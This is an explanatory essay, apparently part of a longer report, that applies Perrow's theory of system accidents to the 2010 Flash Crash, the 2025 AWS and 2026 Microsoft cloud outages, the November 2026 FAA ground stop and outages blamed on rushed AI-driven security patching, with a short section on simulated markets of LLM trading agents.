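*Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, a Nautilus article by the risk consultant Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall of the University of California, Irvine, applies Perrow's theory to the crash. It traces the complexity to the layers of technology built by exchanges, data providers and traders, and to trading strategies that firms keep secret from one another. It attributes the tight coupling to speed, models that relied on similar inputs, and safety checks that made many firms stop trading under the same conditions. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022), which draws on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm, also concludes that automated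 markets are prone to the accidents Perrow described. It suggests that trading firms could reduce some of the risk by adopting practices from high-reliability organizations. However, these practices would not have let a firm see the other firms' rules.

### Five seconds of slack

The exchange had designed its pause for cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the pause began when such orders would have moved the E-mini more than six points. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded. An auction then set a new starting price.

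CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with bringing back buyers and starting the recovery. The fund company's selling partly supports this. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were rising. The market absorbed the second batch more than twice as fast as the first, so the size of the order cannot have been the only problem.

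Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of SPY trades had been reaching the public data feed later and later since about the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have left because they could not trust the data and returned when the label showed that the reports were late. The pause may also have made the correction possible. The SEC and CFTC staff did not regard data delays as the primary cause.

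Pauses by individual firms had the opposite effect from the exchange's pause. When a market maker's program stopped, its buy orders disappeared while other traders' sell orders kept arriving. The exchange's pause stopped all trading for five seconds, which gave new buy orders time to come in. Five seconds was enough for programs, but the firms' staff needed minutes to work out what was happening, and individual shares took longer to recover than the E-mini.

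The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture and two other large companies that afternoon, but other venues kept trading the same shares. According to CME Group, which had an interest in drawing attention to the share market, orders moved to venues that may have had fewer buyers, and the three companies' shares kept falling while futures rose.

### Trading halts as decoupling

On 20 May the SEC's chairman told Congress that the agency was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. From June, if a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped on every American market for five minutes. The rule applied at first to companies in the S&P 500. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing it with a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving band of prices and halts trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

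These halts are decoupling in Perrow's sense, because they give people time to check a price before it sets off more selling. They can also cause trouble, as they did on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day. Market makers use the prices of the shares an exchange-traded fund holds to price the fund, and they trade those shares to protect themselves. With many of the shares halted or not yet open, they could not reliably price the funds or protect themselves, so they offered much less for the funds or did not trade them. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by more than 20%, while the index fell by about 5%. The funds then hit their own limits and stopped trading too.

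Halting trading in one share stops traders from buying and selling it, but the share remains linked to everything whose price depends on it. Halting the whole market would avoid this problem but would also stop sound trades. The United States also has market-wide halts, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger them.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report blamed the large sale in a market already under stress. Clearfield and Weatherall report CME's objection that such sales were too small or too common to cause a crash. But only two sales as large had taken place in a single day in the previous year, and the fund company had carried out its own earlier one much more slowly.

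Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the CFTC, examined records of more than 15,000 trading accounts. They defined high-frequency traders as the 16 busiest accounts that traded all day without building up large holdings. These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a larger group of slower intermediaries never held more than about 1,500. Neither group could have absorbed an order for 75,000 contracts. The relationship between the high-frequency traders' holdings and prices was the same during the crash as on the three previous days, so they did not change their behaviour, but the slower group did.

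In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the later paper, they tracked how holdings and prices moved together "without making causal inferences".

Another explanation for the crash involves Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, or placing large orders that he intended to cancel, to make others think that many people wanted to sell. British police arrested him in 2015. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, according to Dechert (2020), the law firm that defended him, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

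Sarao's guilty plea does not show that he caused the crash, and Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that he did. They reconstructed the full list of waiting orders at each millisecond. Sarao's orders sat far from the current price, and imbalances between buy and sell orders that far away had almost no relationship to later price movements. They could not rule out that some secret program had reacted to his orders. But they argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else in the market could have foreseen it.

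Clearfield and Weatherall thought the search for a culprit was a mistake. They compared the market to a sandpile, in which any grain can start an avalanche once the pile is steep enough. This fits Perrow's view of triggers, but it makes the trigger seem less important than it was. Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when markets were under similar stress and the exchange handled a record number of messages. The E-mini followed much the same path that afternoon but did not plunge. Stress and heavy message traffic were therefore not enough to cause a crash, although the exchanges had introduced some of the new trading halts by then.

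The collapse of individual shares fits Perrow's definition of a system accident better than the fall in the E-mini does. The E-mini's fall was partly an overload of a kind already described. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Huang and Wang in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms market makers and causes a crash without any bad news. A presidential commission had also described how automatic selling and arbitrage between futures and shares fed the crash of October 1987. The collapse of individual shares required market makers to pause at the same time and customers' orders to trade against quotes that nobody had meant to honour. Both features were well known, but the official summary cites no earlier warning about the combination. Reviewers for the UK government later called for national simulations of financial markets, on the scale of weather forecasting, to find such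 failures before they happen.

### Markets with AI traders

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Researchers are now testing what happens when large language models, which can read news and choose their own trades, replace them. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes how this could plausibly lead to another crash if models with similar training adopt similar strategies and all try to sell at once. It presents this as a possibility that no one has observed.

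*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested part of this idea in a simulated market for a single asset. In each run, one family of models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) traded alongside a market maker and "noise traders", which traded random amounts. At each step, everyone saw the same market state, and the balance of their orders then moved the price. The experimenters gradually replaced noise traders with models until only models remained. With all three families, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the models' share rose. The models detected mispricing and traded to correct it, so acting alike did not have to destabilize the market.

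Traders who act at random are an easy standard to beat, and with one asset nothing could spread from futures to shares. The market's depth also matters. Suppose that each of *N* models buys λ units for every dollar by which the price is too low, and that each unit bought raises the price by δ dollars. One round of trading then multiplies the error in the price by:

1 − δλ*N*

If δλ is 0.01, 50 models halve the error in each round and 100 remove it in one. With 150 they overshoot, but the error still shrinks. With more than 200, each swing is larger than the last. The models judge value equally well in every case, and the danger comes from all of them correcting the same error at once. If the market became a hundred times thinner, as the E-mini roughly did on 6 May, δ would rise about a hundredfold and three models would be enough to make the swings grow. Making the models trade in turn would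 prevent the overshoot, because each would see a price that the earlier ones had already corrected.

Evidence is growing that AI models act alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula for averaging forecasts, that implies a correlation of about 0.68 between their errors, close to the 0.77 that Spiro measured. The paper also cites a simulated market in which models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced the asset together, and more capable models acted more alike.

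The same paper combines these two lines of work by feeding the measured decisions of language models into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated trading to become a crash. It also tests the controls that market rules require of automated traders. None of the academic trading systems it rates had those controls.

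## The AWS outage of October 2025 and the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

In the Flash Crash, trading firms' automatic pauses protected each firm but left everyone else with fewer buyers. Cloud companies, which rent out computing from their own data centres, rely on similar safeguards. Their programs detect a failing machine, send its traffic elsewhere and start a replacement, usually before customers notice. Programs of this kind helped turn small faults into outages that lasted most of a day at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 and at Microsoft in November 2026.

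These programs were ordinary automation, not AI, but the outages matter for AI because much of it runs on the same clouds and networks. In November 2025, a configuration file that had doubled in size crashed the traffic-routing software of Cloudflare, a network provider. The outage affected OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the monitoring company ThousandEyes. Some companies have also begun to give AI agents the same permissions as such programs. Both AWS and Microsoft described their control software in unusual detail, so outsiders can follow each failure step by step.

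### How DynamoDB lost its address

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs lost contact with DynamoDB in northern Virginia. DynamoDB is a database that AWS runs for its customers and for many of its own services. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines, but its DNS record had become empty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the loss to two automated processes that were updating the record at the same time.

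A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records because it spreads requests over a very large number of load balancers, which share out work among servers. A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan for which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Another program, the Enactor, copies the plan into AWS's DNS service. AWS ran an Enactor in each of three separate groups of data centres so that updates would continue if one group failed.

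An Enactor usually finishes quickly. That night, one had long delays while another ran at normal speed. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events follows AWS's account.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than the last plan applied | – | 99 |
| 2 | Meets delays and keeps retrying | Applies plan 140 everywhere | 140 |
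| 3 | Reaches the record and writes plan 100 | Starts deleting plans much older than 140 | 100 |
| 4 | – | Deletes plan 100 | None |

Deleting the plan removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so the automation could not repair the damage. Engineers identified the DNS record as the source by 12:38 a.m., but some of their own tools needed repair before the engineers could go further. They restored the record by 2:25 a.m.

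Each safeguard worked as its designers intended. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran, but its result went out of date during the delay. Retrying an update until it succeeds is a sensible way to handle a temporary obstacle. Each update was a transaction, which prevented two Enactors from leaving a mixture of two plans in one record. The clean-up deleted a plan that was many generations old, but this was safe only if no old plan was in use, which the check was supposed to ensure. The redundancy also contributed, because the failure required one Enactor to overtake another.

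The design still had a fault, which AWS calls a latent defect. A check at the moment of writing, as well as at the start, would have stopped the old plan.

### Trouble after the repair

Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m., but the outage lasted until 2:20 p.m. Most of the remaining trouble came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a temporary lease on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept working normally, but AWS could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

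When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts expired before the program could finish them, and each expired attempt went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". If a program can handle 100 attempts a second and each expires after 60 seconds, it can clear a queue of up to 6,000 in time. If 100,000 attempts arrive together, the first 6,000 succeed and the rest expire while they wait. If the program still spends time on the expired ones, every new attempt waits behind them and expires too. The program then works at full speed without renewing any leases, even after the original fault has gone.

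AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting the management program's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

A further backlog then formed in the program that gives new virtual servers their network settings. Some servers went into use before their settings arrived, so they failed the health checks that AWS's network load balancers run. Many of these checks failed on healthy equipment and passed once the settings came through. The load balancers repeatedly removed and restored machines, which overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results. The delays triggered another safeguard, which took whole groups of data centres out of use for some load balancers. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched that safeguard off, and the healthy machines came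 back into service.

Other safeguards failed in narrower ways. AWS's customer support site moved to another region during the outage, as designed. AWS had also designed it to bypass a program that supplies account details if that program gave no successful response. Instead, the program returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users. Customers of the Redshift data service could not log in with certain credentials anywhere in the world, because Redshift relied on a service in northern Virginia to look up user groups. The outage also affected services well beyond Amazon's own. heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

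AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, throttling based on queue length, and new tests of how the lease system recovers. These three measures would help regardless of why DynamoDB became unreachable.

### Microsoft's overloaded gateways

On 12 November 2026 most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, lost access to their mailboxes. It was one of several large outages that month, and AI's part in them is disputed. The failure reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). It also disrupted Exchange-dependent features in Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive, the security product Defender and the AI assistant Copilot.

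Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the outage to a latent defect in the Windows servers of network gateways that carry users' connections to Exchange. Three conditions triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft describes this combination as "within normal operating parameters" and says it would have caused no harm without the defect.

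Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), issued five days earlier, explains the defect more fully. Engineers introduced the defect in a fix that they had written specially for the gateway servers and began to install in July. Programs use locks to stop two tasks from changing the same data at once. Under certain loads, so many tasks competed for a lock that the server ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding. The fix was installed around the world over several weeks and caused no trouble for more than three months.

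Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service on 12 November. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated fault the day before, but the final report attributed it to maintenance. Microsoft runs two independent gateways of different designs so that services can switch between them. At 1:07 a.m. UTC, an automatic failover moved Teams to the gateway that Exchange uses.

An invented example shows how three conditions that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose the gateway has 100 servers, peak Exchange traffic uses 60% of their total capacity, and Teams adds another 12%. Outside peak hours, both loads halve.

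| Conditions | Load on each working server |
|---|---|
| Peak traffic, all servers working | 60% |
| Peak traffic, 14 servers out | 70% |
| Peak traffic with Teams, all servers working | 72% |
| Quiet hours with Teams, 14 servers out | 42% |
| Peak traffic with Teams, 14 servers out | 84% |

A planner who believes servers can run at up to 100% will see nothing wrong in any row. But if the July fix made servers freeze at 80%, the last row describes an outage. The real defect also depended on the type of hardware and the mix of traffic, so it had no single threshold. The example still explains how Microsoft could regard the conditions as normal, because its limits described the gateway as it had been before July.

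### From one server to the whole fleet

When a server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic management sends its users to other servers. In the example, the first frozen server raises the load on the other 85 only slightly, but that load is already above 80%. Once 14 servers have frozen, the remaining 72 are running at 100%, and losing another would overload them even without the defect. Microsoft reported that the failure spread through its fleet in less than two hours and, at its worst, left more than 80% of the servers unresponsive.

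Microsoft dates the start of the incident to 4:20 p.m. UTC, three minutes after its automation began redirecting traffic. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), an analysis of internet traffic data, puts it at 5:35 p.m. The later time probably marks when scattered failures became a collapse. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, which summarizes the same data, reports that 14 minutes later half of the 32 worst-affected locations were handling less than half their normal traffic. Within an hour Exchange traffic was down 84%. Engineers may therefore have had more than an hour to stop the redirection, but only if they had understood that it was spreading the fault.

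Microsoft had divided the gateway into partitions to contain failures, grouping thousands of "capacity units" into regions. What Microsoft called a separate issue prevented the partitions from containing this failure. That issue belongs among the main causes, although Microsoft's list of three conditions omits it. If the partitions had worked, the same defect might have caused only a regional outage. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists the failed containment system alongside the bug and the reduced capacity.

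Recovery was slow for much the same reason as at AWS. Servers that came back received all the waiting traffic and froze again. Users' devices kept trying to connect, and CircleID reports up to 68% more connection attempts than expected. If the load in the example rose by 68%, it would be about 121% of what all 100 servers could handle, so even a repaired fleet could not accept everyone at once. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the effects of a fault keep an outage going after the trigger has gone.

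Engineers usually end an outage of this kind by undoing the latest change. Microsoft did so in an earlier Azure failure by restoring the "last known good" configuration, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. This time the faulty change was months old, and the usual rollback tools could not reverse it quickly. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code. They then took large groups of servers out of service, sometimes more than half of those in a region, installed the update and restarted them.

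Microsoft says the incident ended at 4:10 p.m. on 13 November, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365, recounts in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) that he got his email back after nearly 18 hours. Some messages never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). The update removed the immediate defect, but 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* notes that Microsoft's further steps run into 2027 and that some have no date.

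### Recovery as a path for failure

| | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar beforehand | Delayed updates, retries, deletion of old plans | Maintenance, Teams failovers, daily peaks |
| Unknown beforehand | The order of steps that could delete a plan in use | The lock problem under heavy load |
| Recovery mechanism that spread the failure | Repeated lease renewals and health-check failovers | Redirection of traffic, made worse by users' devices reconnecting |
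| Missing slack | Time to renew every lease before attempts expired | Another gateway large enough for Exchange |
| How people ended it | Limited the work, restarted machines, switched off a failover | Removed servers in groups, changed the code, restarted them |

Rerouting traffic is usually the right response. Microsoft 365 had a worldwide disruption on 2 April 2026, and ThousandEyes reports that rerouting traffic resolved it in a little over an hour. Rerouting helps if the fault is confined to the broken machine, but it does harm if the traffic triggers the fault, because the fault then appears wherever the traffic goes. A server's failure to respond does not show the automation which case applies, much as a full pressurizer did not show the operators at Three Mile Island whether the core was covered.

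The health checks at AWS had a similar weakness. A failed check normally means that a machine is broken, so removing it protects customers. That morning, checks often failed because a new server's network settings had not yet arrived, and removing equipment only reduced capacity.

Slack in the system visibly affected who suffered. AWS customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. Teams moved from the failing gateway to one with a different design, so its chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange was too big to move. *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026) quotes Kelly Yeh, who runs a company that sells Microsoft services, as saying that failover measures should have protected customers. Failover did protect Teams, but an earlier failover had helped overload the gateway.

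In the invented example, turning away one request in twenty at the start would have cut the load on each server from 84% to just under 80%, and nothing would have frozen. But nobody would have seen a reason to turn customers away while the servers appeared to have spare capacity.

### Would better testing have caught the bugs?

Both companies traced their outages to faulty code, so the outages may have been ordinary software bugs that Perrow's theory does not help explain. Microsoft's account supports this view. The company's load tests missed the defect partly because its laboratories tended to use weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the problem was worse on newer machines with more cores. A test on the newest hardware with a realistic mix of traffic would probably have found it.

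The race at AWS also looks easy to find once someone isolates it. The slow Enactor checks and then writes, while the fast one checks, writes and then deletes old plans. These five steps can happen in ten orders. In two of them, the slow Enactor checks before the fast one writes, then writes after the fast one writes but before it deletes, which leaves the record empty. An engineer could work this out on paper, and a model checker, a program that tries every order of steps in a simplified description of a system, would find it at once.

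However, the description would have to include the right details. The clean-up deletes only plans much older than the current one, so an engineer who modelled two consecutive plans would see the old one briefly in force and expect the next update to correct it. The serious fault appears only if the slow Enactor has fallen many plans behind, and the engineer has to think of that before building the model.

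Running the real system for longer is a poor substitute. Suppose each region has a long enough delay once a month, and the slow Enactor's write is then equally likely to land at any moment in a ten-minute period, of which one second is dangerous. The race would occur on average once every 600 months, or 50 years, in each region. A week of testing in one region would have about one chance in 2,600 of producing it, but a company with 30 regions would have it happen about every 20 months.

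About 200 well-chosen tests can include every setting of any four conditions out of twenty that can each be on or off. The twenty have more than a million combinations, but each test covers many small ones at once. These tests would have been enough for Microsoft if high traffic, reduced capacity, Teams traffic and many-core hardware had been among the twenty conditions. Knowing which conditions to vary is harder. Testing the weakest machines is a reasonable way to look for overload, but it made this defect harder to find because the defect required many-core hardware.

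Gradual release, the usual safeguard against problems that lab tests miss, did not help Microsoft either. After two outages at the software company Asana in February 2025, ThousandEyes recommended it as a way to limit the impact of interactions that companies cannot test for. Microsoft released its July fix gradually, but the dangerous conditions did not occur together until the fix was on every gateway.

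Better testing could therefore have caught each defect, but the defects were triggers in Perrow's sense, and other events could have set off similar failures. Without the race condition at AWS, the lease system would have been just as liable to collapse after any other loss of DynamoDB that lasted long enough. At Microsoft, any fault that froze servers under load could have spread in the same way while the barriers between partitions were not working.

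Judged by what had been foreseen, AWS's outage is closer to a system accident than Microsoft's. AWS had no procedure for the lease collapse, which suggests that its engineers had not expected one. Microsoft had foreseen that a failure might spread from one part of the gateway to another, because it had built barriers to stop that. It had not foreseen the particular defect, or that the barriers would be ineffective on the day. According to The Stack, Microsoft had blamed an earlier outage, on 9 December 2025, on a policy change that affected traffic balancing. That was a warning that traffic handling was a weak point, but it was too general to identify the lock.

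Outsiders cannot tell how often testing catches such defects, because the public record consists mostly of large failures. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers. A near miss, in which an Enactor wrote an old plan but the clean-up missed it by a second, would not qualify, although it would be the software equivalent of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. The NRC collects and scores partial failures of that kind at reactors. Similar records from cloud companies would show whether warning signs usually precede dangerous interactions.

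## The US outages of November 2026 and the rush to patch

On Friday 13 November 2026, about four hours after Microsoft's email outage ended, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departing flights in the country. Over the next four days, customers of several large banks had trouble using their accounts, United Airlines held back departures, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Many people suspected a cyberattack, but officials found no sign of one. Some officials offered another explanation, that AI models are finding software flaws so quickly that organizations install patches before testing them properly. There is some evidence for this at the banks and the NSA, but none for the FAA's ground stop.

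### A new router in Arkansas

Air traffic controllers track aircraft by radar and talk to pilots by radio, and the FAA's telecommunications network carries both kinds of signal between its sites. The contractor L3Harris has run the network since 2002. Parts of it still use time-division multiplexing, an old telephone technique that gives each connection a fixed share of a line.

According to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts hit the network every four to five seconds. The attempts disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which mainly handle high-altitude flights, and at several of the facilities that guide aircraft near airports. The FAA halted departures at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and allowed them again at 8:15. Investigators found excess network traffic at a radar site in Amarillo,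 Texas, and at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris was installing a new router. The network settled once L3Harris had blocked both sites. A modern web server would easily handle 200 to 250 attempts a second, so the old equipment had little capacity to spare.

The explanation of how the flood began changed over the next two weeks. On the first day, unnamed sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (2026) blamed a network update that caused a reboot and a crash. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports the fuller account that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. An L3Harris technician had first tried to install the new equipment on 21 October and failed. He went back on 13 November, not knowing that the site's main fibre-optic line had a fault. The fault made the connection unstable,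 so the router could not configure itself properly. The technician forced the change through, which set off what Bedford called a "firestorm" of signals on the backup copper line.

L3Harris had published its own finding the day before, blaming an incompatibility between two types of router that a recent upgrade of a circuit from copper to fibre had made worse (The Straits Times, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, 2026). It also asked a router manufacturer to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made the new device, replied that the device was not a router and had worked as L3Harris configured it. It also said it did not make the router that needed new software, as Burke (2026) reports in *‘Incompatibility Between Two Different Network Routers’ Caused FAA Air Ground-Stop Network Shutdown*. Cisco, which made the old routers, did not comment.

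These accounts are compatible. Bedford told the subcommittee that nobody had noticed the design flaw until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". He probably meant the faulty line, the forced installation and the clash between the two types of router. Each party stresses an element that was somebody else's responsibility. The FAA blames the installation, L3Harris the routers and HPE the configuration. The investigation may change the explanation again, since ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes Bedford's account as the preliminary root cause.

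The administration's funding requests gave the FAA another reason to choose its words carefully. The administration had asked Congress for $30 billion to upgrade air traffic control a few days before the ground stop, and afterwards it asked for $50 billion. The FAA's first statement blamed the old network and not its modernization programme. The old equipment did fail under the flood, but the technician's installation of the new device, which was part of that programme, started the flood.

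To prevent a repeat, the FAA turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones. A device that broadcasts sends its message to every device it can reach instead of to one address. As an invented example, suppose a broadcast reaches 50 devices, and each has a probability *q* of reacting with a broadcast of its own. Each message then leads to 50*q* more on average, so the messages die out if *q* is below 2% and multiply until they fill the network if it is above 2%. Even a rare reaction can therefore cause a flood. Without broadcasting, each message reaches one device and can provoke at most one more. Turning off broadcasts is a form of decoupling, and it should help even if the investigators are wrong about the original fault.

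L3Harris said years of analysis and testing had not revealed the incompatibility. The government pointed out that 68 similar devices had been installed without trouble, but that was too few to be reassuring. If one installation in 1,000 floods the network, there is about a 93% chance that 68 installations will cause no floods. Bedford said the FAA is replacing 2,000 of the old routers, and at that rate about two of the replacements would flood the network.

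Earlier warnings were vague. Bedford compared the failure with outages in 2010 and 2023, but the 2023 outage had a different cause, since it began when contract workers deleted critical files. The failed installation on 21 October was a more specific warning, because it gave L3Harris three weeks to find the faulty line. In hindsight it resembles the accident at Davis-Besse, but a failed installation usually leads only to a second visit, and Perrow warned against reading too much into such signs. He would have called forcing the change through a retrospective error, since the technician did not know about the line. A more serious weakness was that one person at a remote radio site could disrupt the whole country's network on a Friday afternoon. According to Bedford, neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed the flaw beforehand, so the ground stop was close to a system accident.

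None of these accounts identifies AI as a contributor to the failure. The FAA said the outage was unrelated to SMART, a system that gathers data and does not feed air traffic control. Officials also saw no connection to the Microsoft outage, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026).

### Safe landings and a nationwide halt

Air traffic control was one of the Berkeley researchers' main examples of a high-reliability organization, and the ground stop tested it severely. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all of them landed safely.

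Slack that the FAA had built in helped. Centres have backup radio transmitters and receivers, and switching to them rarely takes more than a minute, as Scribner (2026) explains in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*. Pilots who lose contact with their controller can try other frequencies or call another facility. Some frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, so controllers could still track aircraft and talk to pilots.

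The halt itself also helped. With few aircraft taking off, the number in the air could only fall, so controllers had less to do as the afternoon went on. At AWS and Microsoft, by contrast, automated recovery kept sending work to machines that were already failing. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page described the order as a measure taken "out of an abundance of caution". Critics of the Berkeley group had argued that authority to stop works well only where there is a safe state to fall back on, and aircraft that had not yet left were already in one.

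The landings are weaker statistical evidence than they appear. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,500 flights without an accident show only that the accident rate was below about one in 1,200 flights. Ordinary airline flying is far safer than that. The flights also shared the same disturbance, so they were not independent trials.

Although the aircraft landed safely, the extent of the halt exposes a weakness in air traffic control. Leveson and her colleagues had credited the system's safety to its decoupled sectors, but the sectors were coupled through one network that carried both radar and radio. One installation in Arkansas could therefore disrupt both of a controller's links to aircraft in 17 centres at once.

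That afternoon the air traffic system was safe but unreliable, a distinction Leveson's group had drawn. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the ground stop did not cause them all. Over three days, the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times.

The description "high-reliability" may also not fit every organization involved. Controllers and pilots coped well, but L3Harris installs the routers, and its technician had less information about the state of the line than a carrier crew would expect to have about its arresting gear. Roberts had acknowledged this gap between a unit and its larger organization, and Bedford seemed to accept it when he promised "better surveillance on our contractor".

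### From a flaw to an outage

The patching explanation is about a different kind of failure, in which the trigger is a security fix. It runs through several organizations:

1. A software maker, a bank or a government agency uses an AI model to search its programs for flaws, and the model finds far more than people had.
2. Software makers publish fixes in much larger numbers than before.
3. Attackers have similar models and can also exploit the flaws that the makers have just made public, so every user of the software has less time to install the fixes.
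4. Users install many fixes at once, often without full testing.
5. One of the fixes changes something on which an older system depends, and a service fails.
6. Staff repair the service while the search for flaws continues, including in the new code.

There is good evidence for the early steps. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites the security firm Qualys, which counted more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many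 as a year before. Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in November than in October, but the year-on-year ratio rose from about eight to nearly 20 because it had fixed only about 60 in November 2025.

The fourth step relies on statements from security specialists. Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of a company that tests clients' defences, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without the full testing cycle. These patches change the parts of a system that everything else depends on. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update.

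Suppose one fix in 10,000 causes an outage. An organization that installs 170 fixes a month then has just under a 2% chance of an outage that month. If it installs 1,400, the chance is 13%, and if haste also doubles the failure rate, the chance is about 24%.

Fixes can also interact with one another. 170 fixes form about 14,000 possible pairs and 1,400 form nearly 980,000, so eight times as many fixes create 68 times as many pairs that might clash. Most pairs affect unrelated programs, and no customer runs every Microsoft product, so the real increase is much smaller. But the person who approves a patch is badly placed to spot the pairs that do clash. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that this person sees a recommendation but not the systems that the patch affects.

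In Perrow's terms, the rush to patch tightens the coupling between organizations. When attackers took months to exploit a newly published flaw, a bank could test the fix on a copy of its systems and wait to see whether other banks had trouble with it. AI has removed some of that slack. Organizations preparing for the year 2000 had known their deadline for years, whereas those fixing a newly found flaw don't know when somebody will attack it.

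Specialists disagree about whether the rush will pass. Steinhauer expects a peak, followed by a decline once companies have fixed the underlying problems. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, expects better models to keep finding more, according to Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). If a model can find *N* flaws in a system, and each fix introduces a new one with probability *r*, the total number of fixes needed is:

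*N*/(1 − *r*)

With *r* at 10%, fixing 1,000 flaws takes about 1,111 fixes, so the last step of the loop does little harm by itself. Steinhauer is probably right about any one generation of models, but Calvin argues that each new generation increases *N*, so organizations will face another peak.

### Who blames the patches

Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, blamed the banks' recent glitches on "real-time AI cybersecurity patching" and assured customers that their money was safe, according to the summary in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). He was in a position to know what his engineers had been doing. The explanation also suits him, because a bank that fails while hurrying to protect its customers looks better than one that fails through carelessness.

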